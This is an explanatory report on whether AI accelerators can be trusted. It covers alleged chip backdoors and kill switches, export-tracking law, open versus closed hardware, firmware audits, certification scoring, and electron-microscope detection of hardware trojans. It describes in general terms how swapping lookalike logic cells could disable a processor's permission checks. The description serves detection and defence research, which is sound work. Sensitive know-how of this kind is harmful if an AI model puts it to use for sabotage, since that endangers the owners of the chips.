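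The regulator did not name the experts and published no technical evidence with its accusation, such as a recording of an H20 reporting its location over a network, firmware containing a shutdown command, or an image of a suspicious circuit. It does not appear to have published any since. Its two grounds also do not prove the accusation. The technology could be mature without being in the H20, and the H20 was on sale before Congress received the tracking bill, so the bill cannot be the reason for anything built into the chip.

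Still, the summons shows why a state might not want to rely on a foreign supplier. The CAC had no access to the chip's RTL and firmware, so it had to ask the company it suspected for proof of innocence. Nvidia could hardly have provided that proof without revealing designs it keeps secret. The summons itself did not ban the chip. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not usually an administrative penalty under Chinese law, and that the regulator cited laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

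### What China let its companies buy

China's restrictions on purchases came in stages and did not depend on anyone finding a backdoor. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only domestic AI chips.

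Sales of the H200 in China then needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The following month the Commerce Department began to consider export licences case by case, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports. But in May 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that H200 sales in China had not yet produced any revenue and that she did not know whether China would allow any imports.

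In July Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that each company had to state how many chips it needed and why, and that the total might be less than 200,000. A single large data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) says that the two companies had received 10,000 each by August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that their American licences were thought to cover up to 100,000 chips each, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

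Beijing gave two reasons for its caution, according to The Straits Times: American chips might endanger cybersecurity, and a flood of them would hold back China's own chip industry. The second reason would justify limits even if every H200 were secure, so the limits are weak evidence that Chinese officials believe the backdoor exists. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) described the July decision as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency. A month earlier, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) had reported a draft five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres running on 80 per cent home-grown technology.

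A cap on a suspect supplier's share also makes sense for a buyer who cannot tell whether a chip has a shut-off. If a fifth of a country's accelerators came from that supplier, a remote shutdown would disable at most a fifth of them.

### The US Chip Security Act

The tracking proposals that the CAC mentioned have moved forward since the summons. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, and its wording has changed several times. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed three ways of checking that chips were where they should be: periodic audits on site, periodic certifications by an American company that controls the chips, or signals between a chip and a "trusted, landmark server". It also allowed other methods. An amendment dated the following month, also published by the House Rules Committee (2025),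 was narrower, requiring exported chips to have a mechanism that "permits location verification".

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the record copied in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's main requirement. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism on exported chips "that enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware, a physical measure or periodic audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, wants a stricter law and points out that smugglers could move chips before an audit they knew was coming. If audits proved easy to evade, Commerce would have a reason to prefer signals from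 the chips themselves.

A location check by signal measures how long a chip takes to answer a server in a known place. The server sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip seem further away. To make it seem nearer, the smuggler would have to extract the key and answer from a computer close to the server.

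None of the methods named in these texts would disable a chip. A foreign buyer may still be suspicious, because the bill's supporters are open about its purpose. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, the chairman of the House's China committee praised the bill for "implementing location verification and denying our adversaries access to computing power". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America.

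The bill's supporters have been trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A July report, republished by the Office of Senator Banks as *Tech* (2026), said the bill would be in a package of amendments to the Senate's version, alongside two other bills to restrict China's access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Lawmakers were still negotiating in mid-November, and the final text was due in December.

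### Why national programmes choose RISC-V

An instruction set can also give a foreign company leverage. Anyone making Arm-compatible processors needs permission from Arm, the British company whose designs are in most phones. Arm can refuse, or a government can forbid it to agree. Switching to another instruction set later is expensive, because programmers would have to translate and retest existing software. Nobody can withdraw permission to use RISC-V. The standard is public, and a country could keep building processors from its copy even if the organisation that maintains the standard disappeared. *Advancing European Sovereignty in HPC with RISC-V* (2025), from EuroHPC JU, the European supercomputing body that funds DARE, says that this openness "will enable Europe to develop sovereign HPC [high-performance computing] technologies".

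The RISC-V Foundation, which maintained the standard, was itself a possible weak point. It was an American non-profit, and some foreign members feared that US trade restrictions might cut them off. In November 2019 it announced that it would move to Switzerland, and it re-formed there in 2020 as RISC-V International. It said that no restrictions had affected its work so far and that the move was meant to reduce uncertainty. Moving protects the organisation more than its members and contributors, since American engineers and companies must obey American law wherever it is registered.

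In 2023 members of Congress proposed using that law. After an initial request from the Senate, a bipartisan group of 18 lawmakers asked the White House and the Commerce Department how they planned to stop China from dominating RISC-V technology, and pressed for restrictions on Americans who work with it. *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V* (2023), an open letter published on bunniestudios by Andrew "bunnie" Huang, opposes the restrictions. Huang is an American electronics designer whose products use RISC-V processors.

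Andrew Huang argued that restrictions on RISC-V would mainly hurt Americans. Engineers in Europe, India and China already contributed to the standard, and the processor core in his own products came from Europe. He said companies can build secret designs on a public standard, just as anyone can use a dictionary to write a secret document. Intel and AMD did this with the openly documented x86 instruction set. He added that no government can reliably keep a published standard from its enemies, and that a ban would push American companies towards paying royalties to Arm, which isn't American either. He wanted the government to invest in American companies that make RISC-V chips.

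His argument is convincing for the document but weaker for expertise and unpublished RTL, which a government can restrict and a rival would find harder to replace. Reuters reported in April 2024 that the Commerce Department was reviewing the risks of RISC-V, but the department announced no restriction at that point. The United States could not take the standard back, which is the main argument against a ban and also the reason other states like RISC-V. However, that security covers only the instruction set, so it would not have helped the Chinese designers whose orders TSMC suspended.

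### What a state gains by building at home

National chip programmes help most when foreign suppliers cut off access. Until the American restrictions of November 2026, renting Nvidia chips abroad had been an important way for Chinese companies to get around export limits. AsiaOne reported that Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, was soon considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes. Companies in a country without its own accelerators would not have had this option.

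But Chinese factories could not meet the demand. SMIC, the country's leading foundry, faced limits on expanding its output, and three of Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, warned that losing overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the American rule "sets everyone back in China." Still, because China made some of its own chips, losing foreign supply would delay its AI development rather than halt it, which is valuable to a state that expects to be cut off again.

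How well a national chip protects against remote shut-off depends on who holds the key that signs its updates. If a domestic company holds it on domestic soil, a foreign government has no lawful way to order a hostile update, though it could still try to steal the key or recruit an employee. The home government, however, can now order one. This may reassure its own ministries, but a private laboratory that distrusts its government loses the protection of a supplier beyond that government's reach.

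Hidden functions are the hardest of the three to rule out. A state can demand source code from a domestic chipmaker, question its engineers and keep inspectors in the building, none of which China's regulator could do with Nvidia. But these powers are useful only if the inspectors are competent and every important step takes place where the state can send them. An employee of a national contractor can plant a trojan as easily as an employee of Nvidia, and may do so for a foreign intelligence service. A government also cannot assume that a domestic company will follow its wishes. At the December hearing, Scott, referring to Nvidia, asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with sensitive technology without "perpetual oversight".

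National chip programmes help foreign customers least. DARE has 38 partners in 13 countries, so "European control" means that each country relies on designers and officials in others, though shared laws and institutions make this easier. A data centre in Malaysia that replaced Nvidia's accelerators with Huawei's would have no such shared laws or institutions to rely on. It would still depend on firmware written in another country and on that country's willingness to keep delivering, and it would have no more right to inspect Huawei's source code than China had to inspect Nvidia's.

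## Two cases against relying on openness

The main objections to relying on open hardware come from people who otherwise agree on little. Andrew Huang, the electronics designer who opposed American restrictions on RISC-V, publishes his own designs and trusts no vendor. He argues that publishing a design gives buyers no reason to trust the chip they receive. Vendors and certifiers argue that buyers can trust closed chips because outside experts audit them and the chips can report which firmware they run.

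### Software has hashes and chips don't

Building an open-source laptop called Novena with his colleague Sean Cross taught Huang that it could not be trusted, although journalists had presented it as a computer people could trust. In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, a 2019 essay on his blog, bunniestudios, he writes that every modern computer runs several pieces of closed firmware before it reaches the owner's first instruction. Critics told the pair to design their own processor, but Huang, who used to work in the chip business, decided that this would not help. He had edited chip masks, sometimes after a design had gone to the factory, and in a decade of managing suppliers he had dealt with fakes and undisclosed substitutions. An attacker may not need a contact in the factory, because someone can buy a product, tamper with it, repackage it and return it to the seller, who sells it to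 the next customer.

Andrew Huang concluded that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware" and that he had no inherent reason to trust either. *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware* (Huang, Cross and Marble, 2019), the summary of a conference talk, is less blunt and calls open source necessary but far from sufficient. Publishing the source lets people agree that the designer meant well and probably made no mistakes, but there is "no essential link" between that source and the device on someone's desk.

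Open-source software does have such a link. Hardly any users of the Linux kernel have read its more than 25 million lines of code, but they can still benefit from other people's reading. Programmers store each change to the code with a hash that also depends on the hashes of earlier changes, so rewriting an old change alters every later hash. Many projects also support reproducible builds, which means that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical binary file. An auditor in Berlin can read the source, compile it and publish the hash of the result. A user in Nairobi can then hash her own copy, and if the two hashes match, she has the program that the auditor read, no matter whose servers it passed through. Huang calls this a transfer of trust.

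The user in Nairobi can run this check immediately before she starts the program, which leaves an attacker almost no time to change the file. Security engineers call this interval the gap between time of check and time of use. With a chip, the gap can last for months. If a buyer reviews the design, the factory can still change it. If the buyer audits the factory, a courier can swap the chip, and if the buyer carries the chip home, a cleaner can tamper with it later.

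Inspecting a chip under an electron microscope destroys it, so this can't verify a chip that will be used. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) mentions an X-ray method that can image the transistors of an intact chip, but the method needs a light source the size of a building. The owner would have to send the chip there and then trust whoever brought it back.

The chips a buyer uses are therefore not the ones that were inspected. Suppose a laboratory buys 10,000 accelerators, has 50 taken apart and finds nothing wrong. If someone had tampered with a tenth of the shipment, the inspectors would almost certainly have noticed. If only 100 chips had been altered, the inspectors would have missed all of them about 60 per cent of the time. If the attacker had altered a single chip, perhaps one meant for the machine that stores the keys, the inspectors would have had a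 one in 200 chance of catching it. Buyers also cannot assume that parts with the same label have the same contents. Huang once opened a set of microSD memory cards sold as the same Kingston product and found many different constructions inside.

Hashing software also requires a chip to compute the hashes. A chip with a suitable trojan could report the original program's hash for an altered version, so hashing can't verify software if the chip itself can't be trusted.

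"Precisely as trustworthy" is nevertheless too strong. A finished chip is sound only if its design was sound and the factory and couriers delivered that design. If a buyer puts the chance of a sound design at 80 per cent and the chance of honest production and delivery at 90 per cent, the chance of a sound chip is 72 per cent. If public review raises the first figure to 95 per cent, the result rises to about 86 per cent with no change at the factory. The flaws that Mjolnir found in OpenTitan's RTL would be in every chip made from that code, however honest the manufacturer. Huang is right that review alone has a limit, which is 90 per cent in this example. The calculation also overstates the benefit of openness against a capable state, because an attacker who expects reviewers to read the design can tamper with the chip during production instead.

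### An accelerator measured against Huang's principles

Huang responded by designing devices that people can check. His essay gives three principles: keep the hardware simple, verify the entire system, and let users verify and seal their own devices. He and his colleagues applied these to Betrusted, a handheld device for private text and voice chat, login codes and digital currency. It can't browse the web and has no app store. Its keyboard contains only switches and wires, so the owner can pull it out and hold it up to a light. The transistors on its black-and-white screen are large enough to see with a cheap microscope. The processor was the hardest part, and the team chose a programmable chip for it.

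Huang puts simplicity first so that people can rely on their own senses, because any inspection tool would itself have to be verified. Ideally, a user without technical training could check the hardware, perhaps with help from a friend or a friend's friend. No competitive accelerator could meet this standard. A person looking at one transistor a second would need almost 1,600 years to look at 50 billion. Accelerators contain many copies of the same circuits, so an inspector could compare one copy with the next, but only a machine could make that many comparisons.

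The second principle holds because an attacker needs only one weak part. A verified processor does little for a user whose keyboard records every password. Huang praises OpenTitan but says that such chips can't protect a user's private affairs by themselves. An AI laboratory would likewise have to verify everything that handles the model's weights, including the memory stacks, network cards, storage and the ordinary processors that feed the accelerators. Many of these have their own firmware and come from different suppliers. Verifying them all is possible in principle, but an open accelerator would be only a small part of the work.

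The third principle suits a large buyer better. Huang wants users to have enough documentation to check their device, generate its keys themselves and then seal it, so they needn't repeat the whole inspection each time it leaves their sight. A data centre with guards and locked cabinets has a better seal than any handheld device. But a seal only guards against later tampering, so it doesn't help if the chip arrived with a trojan. Owners of Nvidia's H100 also can't replace the built-in identity on which its attestation depends.

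An accelerator could therefore meet the sealing half of the third principle and perhaps, at great expense, the second, but not the first. Huang was writing for individuals, though. In his 2023 paper, he assumes that users can trust no third party, "especially not the vendors", and concedes that this is increasingly a minority view. A government can employ its own microscope operators and programmers, and it may reasonably trust them more than a foreign manufacturer. This weakens the argument from simplicity, because a state can accept inspection tools that Huang's user would have to take on faith, but there is still a gap between checking the hardware and using it.

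### What an inspector gains from the source

Huang never gave up on open chips. In a 2022 article on bunniestudios, he explained why he had agreed to advise Cramium, a start-up designing a security chip whose most important logic would be public. The foundry's non-disclosure agreement still prevented the company from publishing the layout. Huang didn't expect even a public layout to prove that a chip could be trusted, because someone could swap the chip at any step between the foundry and the finished product.

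He did think public RTL would help people test the chip they received. One test is to feed random data to part of the real chip and to a simulation of the same part. If their outputs differ, the chip may contain logic that is missing from the source. Another test is to run part of the chip faster and faster until it fails. The RTL helps an engineer predict which path through the circuit should fail first, and hidden circuits connected to that path would slow it down. If a different path fails first, or the expected one fails too early, the engineer has reason to suspect tampering. Neither test damages the chip, so the owner can test the same chip that will go into service.

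These tests can't prove that a chip is clean. The random data would miss a trojan triggered only by one particular 64-bit number, and a small trojan might slow the circuit too little to notice. Huang says only that the tests limit what a foundry could add undetected. His infrared method for inspecting chips in place has similar limits, and he considers it most effective with open designs. With a closed chip, he writes, "we don't know what we're looking at, or what we're looking for".

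His position is therefore milder than his best-known sentence suggests. Publishing a design does not verify any particular chip, but it gives anyone trying to verify one something to compare it with. Buyers who never make that comparison benefit only from better-reviewed source code.

### The vendors' answer

Vendors can point out that the flaw in the C906, an open design, was in public code for over two years before researchers reported it. A paid auditor has to examine the design, and also gets internal documents and meetings with the engineers. Huang himself accepts that many buyers have little use for source code. The managers who buy security chips in bulk for banks and governments usually hire someone else to do the technical evaluation.

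Secrecy can also protect a chip's owner. Huang's 2022 article says secrecy makes sense when even a short delay for the attacker matters, when the owner controls who gets the hardware, and when the owner would rather destroy the secrets than lose them. He had military equipment in mind. A state that keeps all its accelerators in guarded buildings and has backup copies of its AI models might meet the last two conditions. Accelerators on general sale don't meet the second, because a rival can buy the same chip and take it apart.

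Nvidia made the main statement of the case for closed accelerators in August 2025, after the Chinese regulator summoned the company over the H20. The statement was by David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex. Reber denied that the company's GPUs contain backdoors or kill switches, and argued that nobody should want to build them because a hidden control would be a single point of failure that criminals could also find. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He said security should instead come from several layers of protection, internal testing, "independent validation" and compliance with international standards.

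Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the known backdoor undermined users' confidence. The example supports his claim that backdoors are bad engineering and bad for business. But a foreign buyer may notice that an American agency wanted the backdoor, and that buyers could avoid Clipper because they knew about it. A secret backdoor would not lose the vendor any sales until someone found it. Nvidia's commercial interest is a good reason to doubt that the company would add one voluntarily, but it gives less assurance against one added by a rogue employee or a supplier, or under a government order.

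### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has also published the source code of a tool that monitors its accelerators. In late 2025 it announced an optional monitoring service for customers, and repeated that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, uses a small program called an agent on each server. The agent collects figures such as power use, temperature and errors, and sends them to a website where the operator can see all its GPUs and where they are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that Nvidia could not use the service to switch off a smuggled chip, although the data might help it work out how the chip was smuggled.

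According to Nvidia, the agent can read the state of a machine but not change it. Operators can see what the agent collects by saving samples of the data on their own disks or by reading its code, which Nvidia (2026) released under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone reuse and modify it. This openness benefits an operator worried that the agent might copy customers' data, because they can look for the lines that would do it.

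The service also runs an attestation check once a day or on request. A second Nvidia service compares the results with Nvidia's reference values and reports a pass or fail. The check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Operators of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200 that China argued over, can use the monitoring but not the attestation.

An operator cannot learn anything about the firmware by reading the code of the agent that runs above it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a dedicated security processor begins the boot checks inside Hopper and Blackwell chips. The agent runs on the server, starts long after that processor, and can only pass on what the layers below it report. If the firmware copied a model's weights and left this out of its reports, the agent would send the incomplete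 figures. Some of the software between the agent and the firmware is also closed. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide lists a package with "proprietary" in its name among those the agent needs.

Attestation doesn't replace an independent audit. In Huang's example, a matching hash is valuable because an independent auditor has read the source and compiled the same file. A match with Nvidia's own reference values protects the owner against a tampering courier but not against Nvidia.

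Fleet Intelligence is also no longer optional for some customers. In 2025 Reber dismissed comparisons between a kill switch and a phone's tracking function, on the grounds that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reported that Nvidia chose Fleet Intelligence for the location checks it imposed on overseas cloud companies on 30 November 2026. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, adds that Nvidia will send inspectors to check sites in person. None of this contradicts Nvidia's denial, because the agent still can't disable anything, but publishing the code gave these customers no say in the decision to require it.

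### Audits under non-disclosure

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, runs a scheme that comes closer to what sceptical buyers want. Its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) programme started in 2023 with backing from Microsoft and Google. According to Microsoft, large cloud companies already had their suppliers audited, but usually only the company concerned received the assurance. Under SAFE, an approved auditor examines a device's firmware and signs a statement that other customers can also use. *The OCP Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) Program* includes GPUs among the devices whose firmware needs this kind of assurance.

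*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from the auditor's side. The vendor supplies internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers, and the auditor works out which attacks matter for that device. The review has up to three levels. At the first, auditors look for flaws in a single component, often by reading its firmware source. At the second, they examine how components interact, and in one device they found unclear boundaries between the main system and its protected area. The third covers physical attacks. In recent work, the team quickly showed that an attacker could plausibly get past the firmware checks in a device's main chip by inducing faults. Much of this would have been far harder for outsiders without the source code.

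The auditor reports the flaws to the vendor, tests the repairs and writes a short report for the public, which doesn't pass or fail the device. The vendor decides whether to publish the report but can't claim SAFE's endorsement unless it does. The auditor can refuse to issue a report if the vendor withheld too much information. Each endorsement applies to one product with one version of its firmware, so a firmware update needs another review.

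SAFE is a serious answer to the problem that few people read public code. It works well with attestation for a customer who trusts the auditor, because SAFE establishes that a competent outsider examined a particular firmware release and attestation establishes that the chip is running it. But the audit may not cover the circuit design. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), an auditor's description of its own terms, says that a review of sensitive blocks should "ideally" include the RTL. Even an auditor who reads all of the RTL has the same problem as readers of an open design, because the factory may have built something else.

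Customers who don't trust the auditor get much less from an audit. IOActive gives the vendor a confidential full report and publishes only the short form. The Open Compute Project considers auditors' integrity and reputation as important as their skill, and warns that a conflict of interest makes their reports less valuable. A Chinese ministry is unlikely to trust an American auditor's report on an American chip, and the US government is just as unlikely to trust a Chinese laboratory's report on Huawei. Neither government could repeat the audit, because the source is confidential.

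NCC Group worked more openly when it audited Caliptra, an open root-of-trust block for data-centre chips, under the same scheme. It published the full report, and anyone who doubts the findings can read the same code.

### How Common Criteria scores a published design

Certification may discourage vendors from publishing their designs. Huang, who helped create the mostly open security chip described in bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, reports there that open chips probably score worse under standards such as Common Criteria. As he understands it, evaluators consider how hard a flaw is to find and exploit, and public source code makes this easier. Large customers insist on certificates, so manufacturers keep their designs closed. Trezor, a cryptocurrency wallet maker that was promoting a new, more transparent security chip at the time, complains of a similar problem in *Introducing Tropic Square*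 and adds that Common Criteria gives no credit for widespread outside review.

The scoring tables are public and largely support Huang. The European Union's version is in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It covers small security chips, so it would apply to something like OpenTitan but not to accelerators. Evaluators try to break the chip and give each successful attack points for the effort it took. They score the attack twice, once for working it out and once for repeating it on another chip with the first attacker's instructions, and add the results. An attack worth 31 points or more is hard enough that the chip counts as resistant to attackers with "high" potential, the top rating. A score of 25 to 30 gives a "moderate" rating.

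One factor is knowledge of the design. For working out an attack, public information scores 0 points, information under a non-disclosure agreement scores 2, information that only a few teams inside the company can see scores 6, and details known to a handful of people score the maximum of 9. More than four months of work scores only 6. ENISA places designs based on public source in the public category or at most one step above it.

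In this example, a laser attack that requires knowledge of the design targets two identical chips, one with a published design and one whose design only a few teams can see. The points come from ENISA's tables, but the other figures below are invented.

| Factor | Working it out | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a month: 6 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Chips needed | 10 to 29: 1 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
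| Equipment | Laser workstation: 3 | Laser workstation: 4 |
| Knowledge, published design | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge, closed design | 6 | 0 |
| **Total, published design** | **14** | **12** |
| **Total, closed design** | **20** | **12** |

The published chip scores 26 and gets a moderate rating. The closed one scores 32 and gets the top rating, although its circuits are identical. A similar rule covers special samples that let evaluators run any test program and switch off some defences. Evaluators can add up to 9 points for using these samples if the vendor always keeps them in its own possession, but none if anyone can get one.

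The penalty for openness has limits. Evaluators look for the easiest attack, and if that attack requires no knowledge of the design, a closed chip gets no credit for its secrecy. An open chip can also reach the top rating if breaking it takes enough time and sufficiently expensive equipment. Trezor's complaint is only partly fair, because outside reviewers may find a flaw early enough for the designers to fix it, which removes an attack that would have lowered the score.

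The Baochip shows how publishing a design can help both attackers and buyers. A reader of Huang's article examined the chip's published RTL and noticed that its encryption circuit seemed to use an old method of hiding secrets from anyone measuring its power consumption. Researchers had shown in 2005 that this method can leak. Huang replied that he had not designed or reviewed that block but found the criticism believable. An evaluator rating the difficulty of an attack would add no points for obtaining this design, because it is public. But prospective buyers also learned about the possible weakness from a stranger, at no cost, while the chip was still in early production. CrossBar, which designed the block, thanked the critic for being a pioneer and said that community review works only if a community examines the design.

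ENISA's approach is reasonable for an ordinary bank card, because a thief who must first steal the design faces a harder task, and evaluators inspect the sites where the company keeps it. Evaluators can also study the closed design without lowering its score. But the method assumes that the attacker is an outsider. ENISA counts every organisation involved in developing and producing the chip as part of the developer, including a subcontractor that makes the masks. These are the organisations that a buyer of untrusted compute worries about. If the attacker in the example worked for the vendor, he would already know the closed design, the 6 points would disappear, and both chips would score 26.

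OpenPRoT is an open firmware project for roots of trust. Its *Threat Model* uses the same scoring system without relying on secret designs. The project assumes that attackers know everything about its published code, and treats only the signing keys as critical information.

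## Can a finished chip be checked against its design?

To check whether a factory built the right circuits, someone has to compare the silicon with the layout, the drawing from which the factory made its masks. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tried this on four complete chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They assumed that the layout was trustworthy and that an attacker had changed the chip at the factory or in transit. The chips came from 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing processes and contained 3.41 million standard cells in total. A standard cell is a reusable piece of layout, typically a single logic gate.

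The researchers split into a red team, which made ten changes per chip at random positions, and a blue team, which had to find them without knowing where to look. The red team couldn't alter finished chips, so it altered the design files instead, as All About Circuits explains. Either method makes the chip differ from its design in ten places. Four of the ten changes on each chip imitated an attacker adding a logic cell where the design has only filler, which contains no working circuit. The other six imitated an attacker replacing one logic cell with another. The four chips had 40 changes in total, or about one cell in 85,000.

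A chip's transistors lie beneath its layers of wiring, so the blue team reached them from the back. It milled into each chip, etched away the remaining silicon with a chemical and photographed the exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched thousands of overlapping images into one picture and matched it to the coordinates in the layout file, correcting a slight trapezoidal distortion that the stitching had introduced. It could then cut out the image of each cell and label it with the cell type that the layout gave for that position.

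To find added circuits, the software looked for bright dots in supposed filler cells. Vias, the vertical metal connections in logic cells, appear as bright dots, so dots in a filler cell suggest that someone has added a circuit. To find replaced cells, the software compared each cell with a reference image of that cell type and flagged any that looked different.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
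|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells in the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced most of the 517 false alarms. Dust and debris caused 161 false alarms across the four chips. Someone has to look at each false alarm, but checking a few hundred pictures is manageable for a chip with 1.5 million cells.

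The result is encouraging for anyone who has the layout and can spare a chip. But the red team chose its replacements at random, whereas a competent attacker would choose them carefully. The images also show only the lowest layer, so the method would miss a wire rerouted in a higher one.

### Gates that look alike

Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, thought machine learning could probably find the changes they had missed, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues, including Becker, found them with a simpler method that used only the positions of the vias in the same images. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed the dust and noise. They then looked for cells that fitted another type's pattern better than their supposed type's.

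This method found all 24 replaced cells. It also reduced the false alarms for replaced cells in the 28-nanometre chip from 343 to 91, but in the 65-nanometre chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misclassified bright blemishes in the images as vias.

Some cell types with different functions have identical via patterns, so sharper images of this kind would not tell them apart. Dorschel and colleagues scored pairs of cell types by the share of vias that coincide, so 12 matches out of 16 give a score of 0.75 and identical patterns give 1. They considered only pairs with different functions and the same width, since a swapped cell has to fit the available space. Five pairs in the 28-nanometre library scored 1, as did one pair in each of the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. The closest pairs in the 65-nanometre library scored 0.97.

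In nearly all of these pairs, one cell does the opposite of the other. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes the 1 on unchanged. Some inverters and buffers in the 28-nanometre library have identical vias.

To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, the team prepared layouts of Ibex, the RISC-V core in OpenTitan. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, disabled the check on whether a program has permission for what it is trying to do. The swaps left the wires in place and would let any program read stored keys or bypass secure boot. The team did not manufacture these chips, and owners would notice this trojan as soon as an ordinary program did something forbidden. A trojan that stayed inactive until it received a secret signal would need many more swaps.

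Designers can prevent this by telling their layout software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. An attacker could still put one of those cells into the chip, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. Excluding them from the 28-nanometre Ibex increased its area by only 0.013 per cent and its power consumption by 0.022 per cent. Dorschel and colleagues also recommend protecting the layout file against changes on its way to the foundry, which costs less than looking for the changes afterwards. Designers must take both measures before manufacture, so a buyer can only ask whether they did.

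Accelerators use much finer processes than any of these chips. The average similarity between cells was about 0.5 at 28 nanometres, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries, and the team expects cells to become even harder to tell apart as processes shrink. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a single 28-nanometre library. Designers also can't count on the layout to keep attackers out. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest using a 7-nanometre process, in which even highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

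### Who has the layout

The blue team could make its comparison only because it had the layouts, a point often missing from arguments for open hardware. Projects that publish their RTL seldom publish the layout of a modern chip, because the foundry's process design kit is confidential. Someone could download OpenTitan's source code, buy the chip and photograph every cell, but they wouldn't know which cell belonged where. They also couldn't work out the layout from the RTL, because they would need the same confidential kit, software and settings, and would have to repeat every choice the engineers made by hand.

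A closed vendor such as Nvidia has the layouts of its own accelerators and could compare them with samples from TSMC, so it is better placed to catch a dishonest foundry than an outsider with the complete RTL of an open chip. Its customers would have to trust the result, though, and the comparison would not reveal a trojan that someone at Nvidia had put in the layout itself. One of the more practical advantages of a national design programme is that a state able to order a domestic designer to hand over the layout could do the comparison in its own laboratory, even if a foreign foundry made the chip.

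Because the Bochum team had to keep some of its material secret, its public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, contains the microscope images but only simplified layouts, which show the outlines of the cells and not their contents. Dorschel and colleagues could still repeat the search, because they could learn what each type of cell looks like from the chip itself. A vendor could similarly offer buyers a list of which type of cell sits where, without publishing the foundry's drawings. The foundry would have to agree, and the vendor would have to accept that competitors could learn a good deal from the list.

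An inspector without the layout can compare one chip with another. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) describes a system that compares electron-microscope images of a suspect chip with those of a "golden" chip that the inspector trusts. This could expose a chip swapped in transit. But if the foundry had altered the masks, the golden chip would probably have the same trojan.

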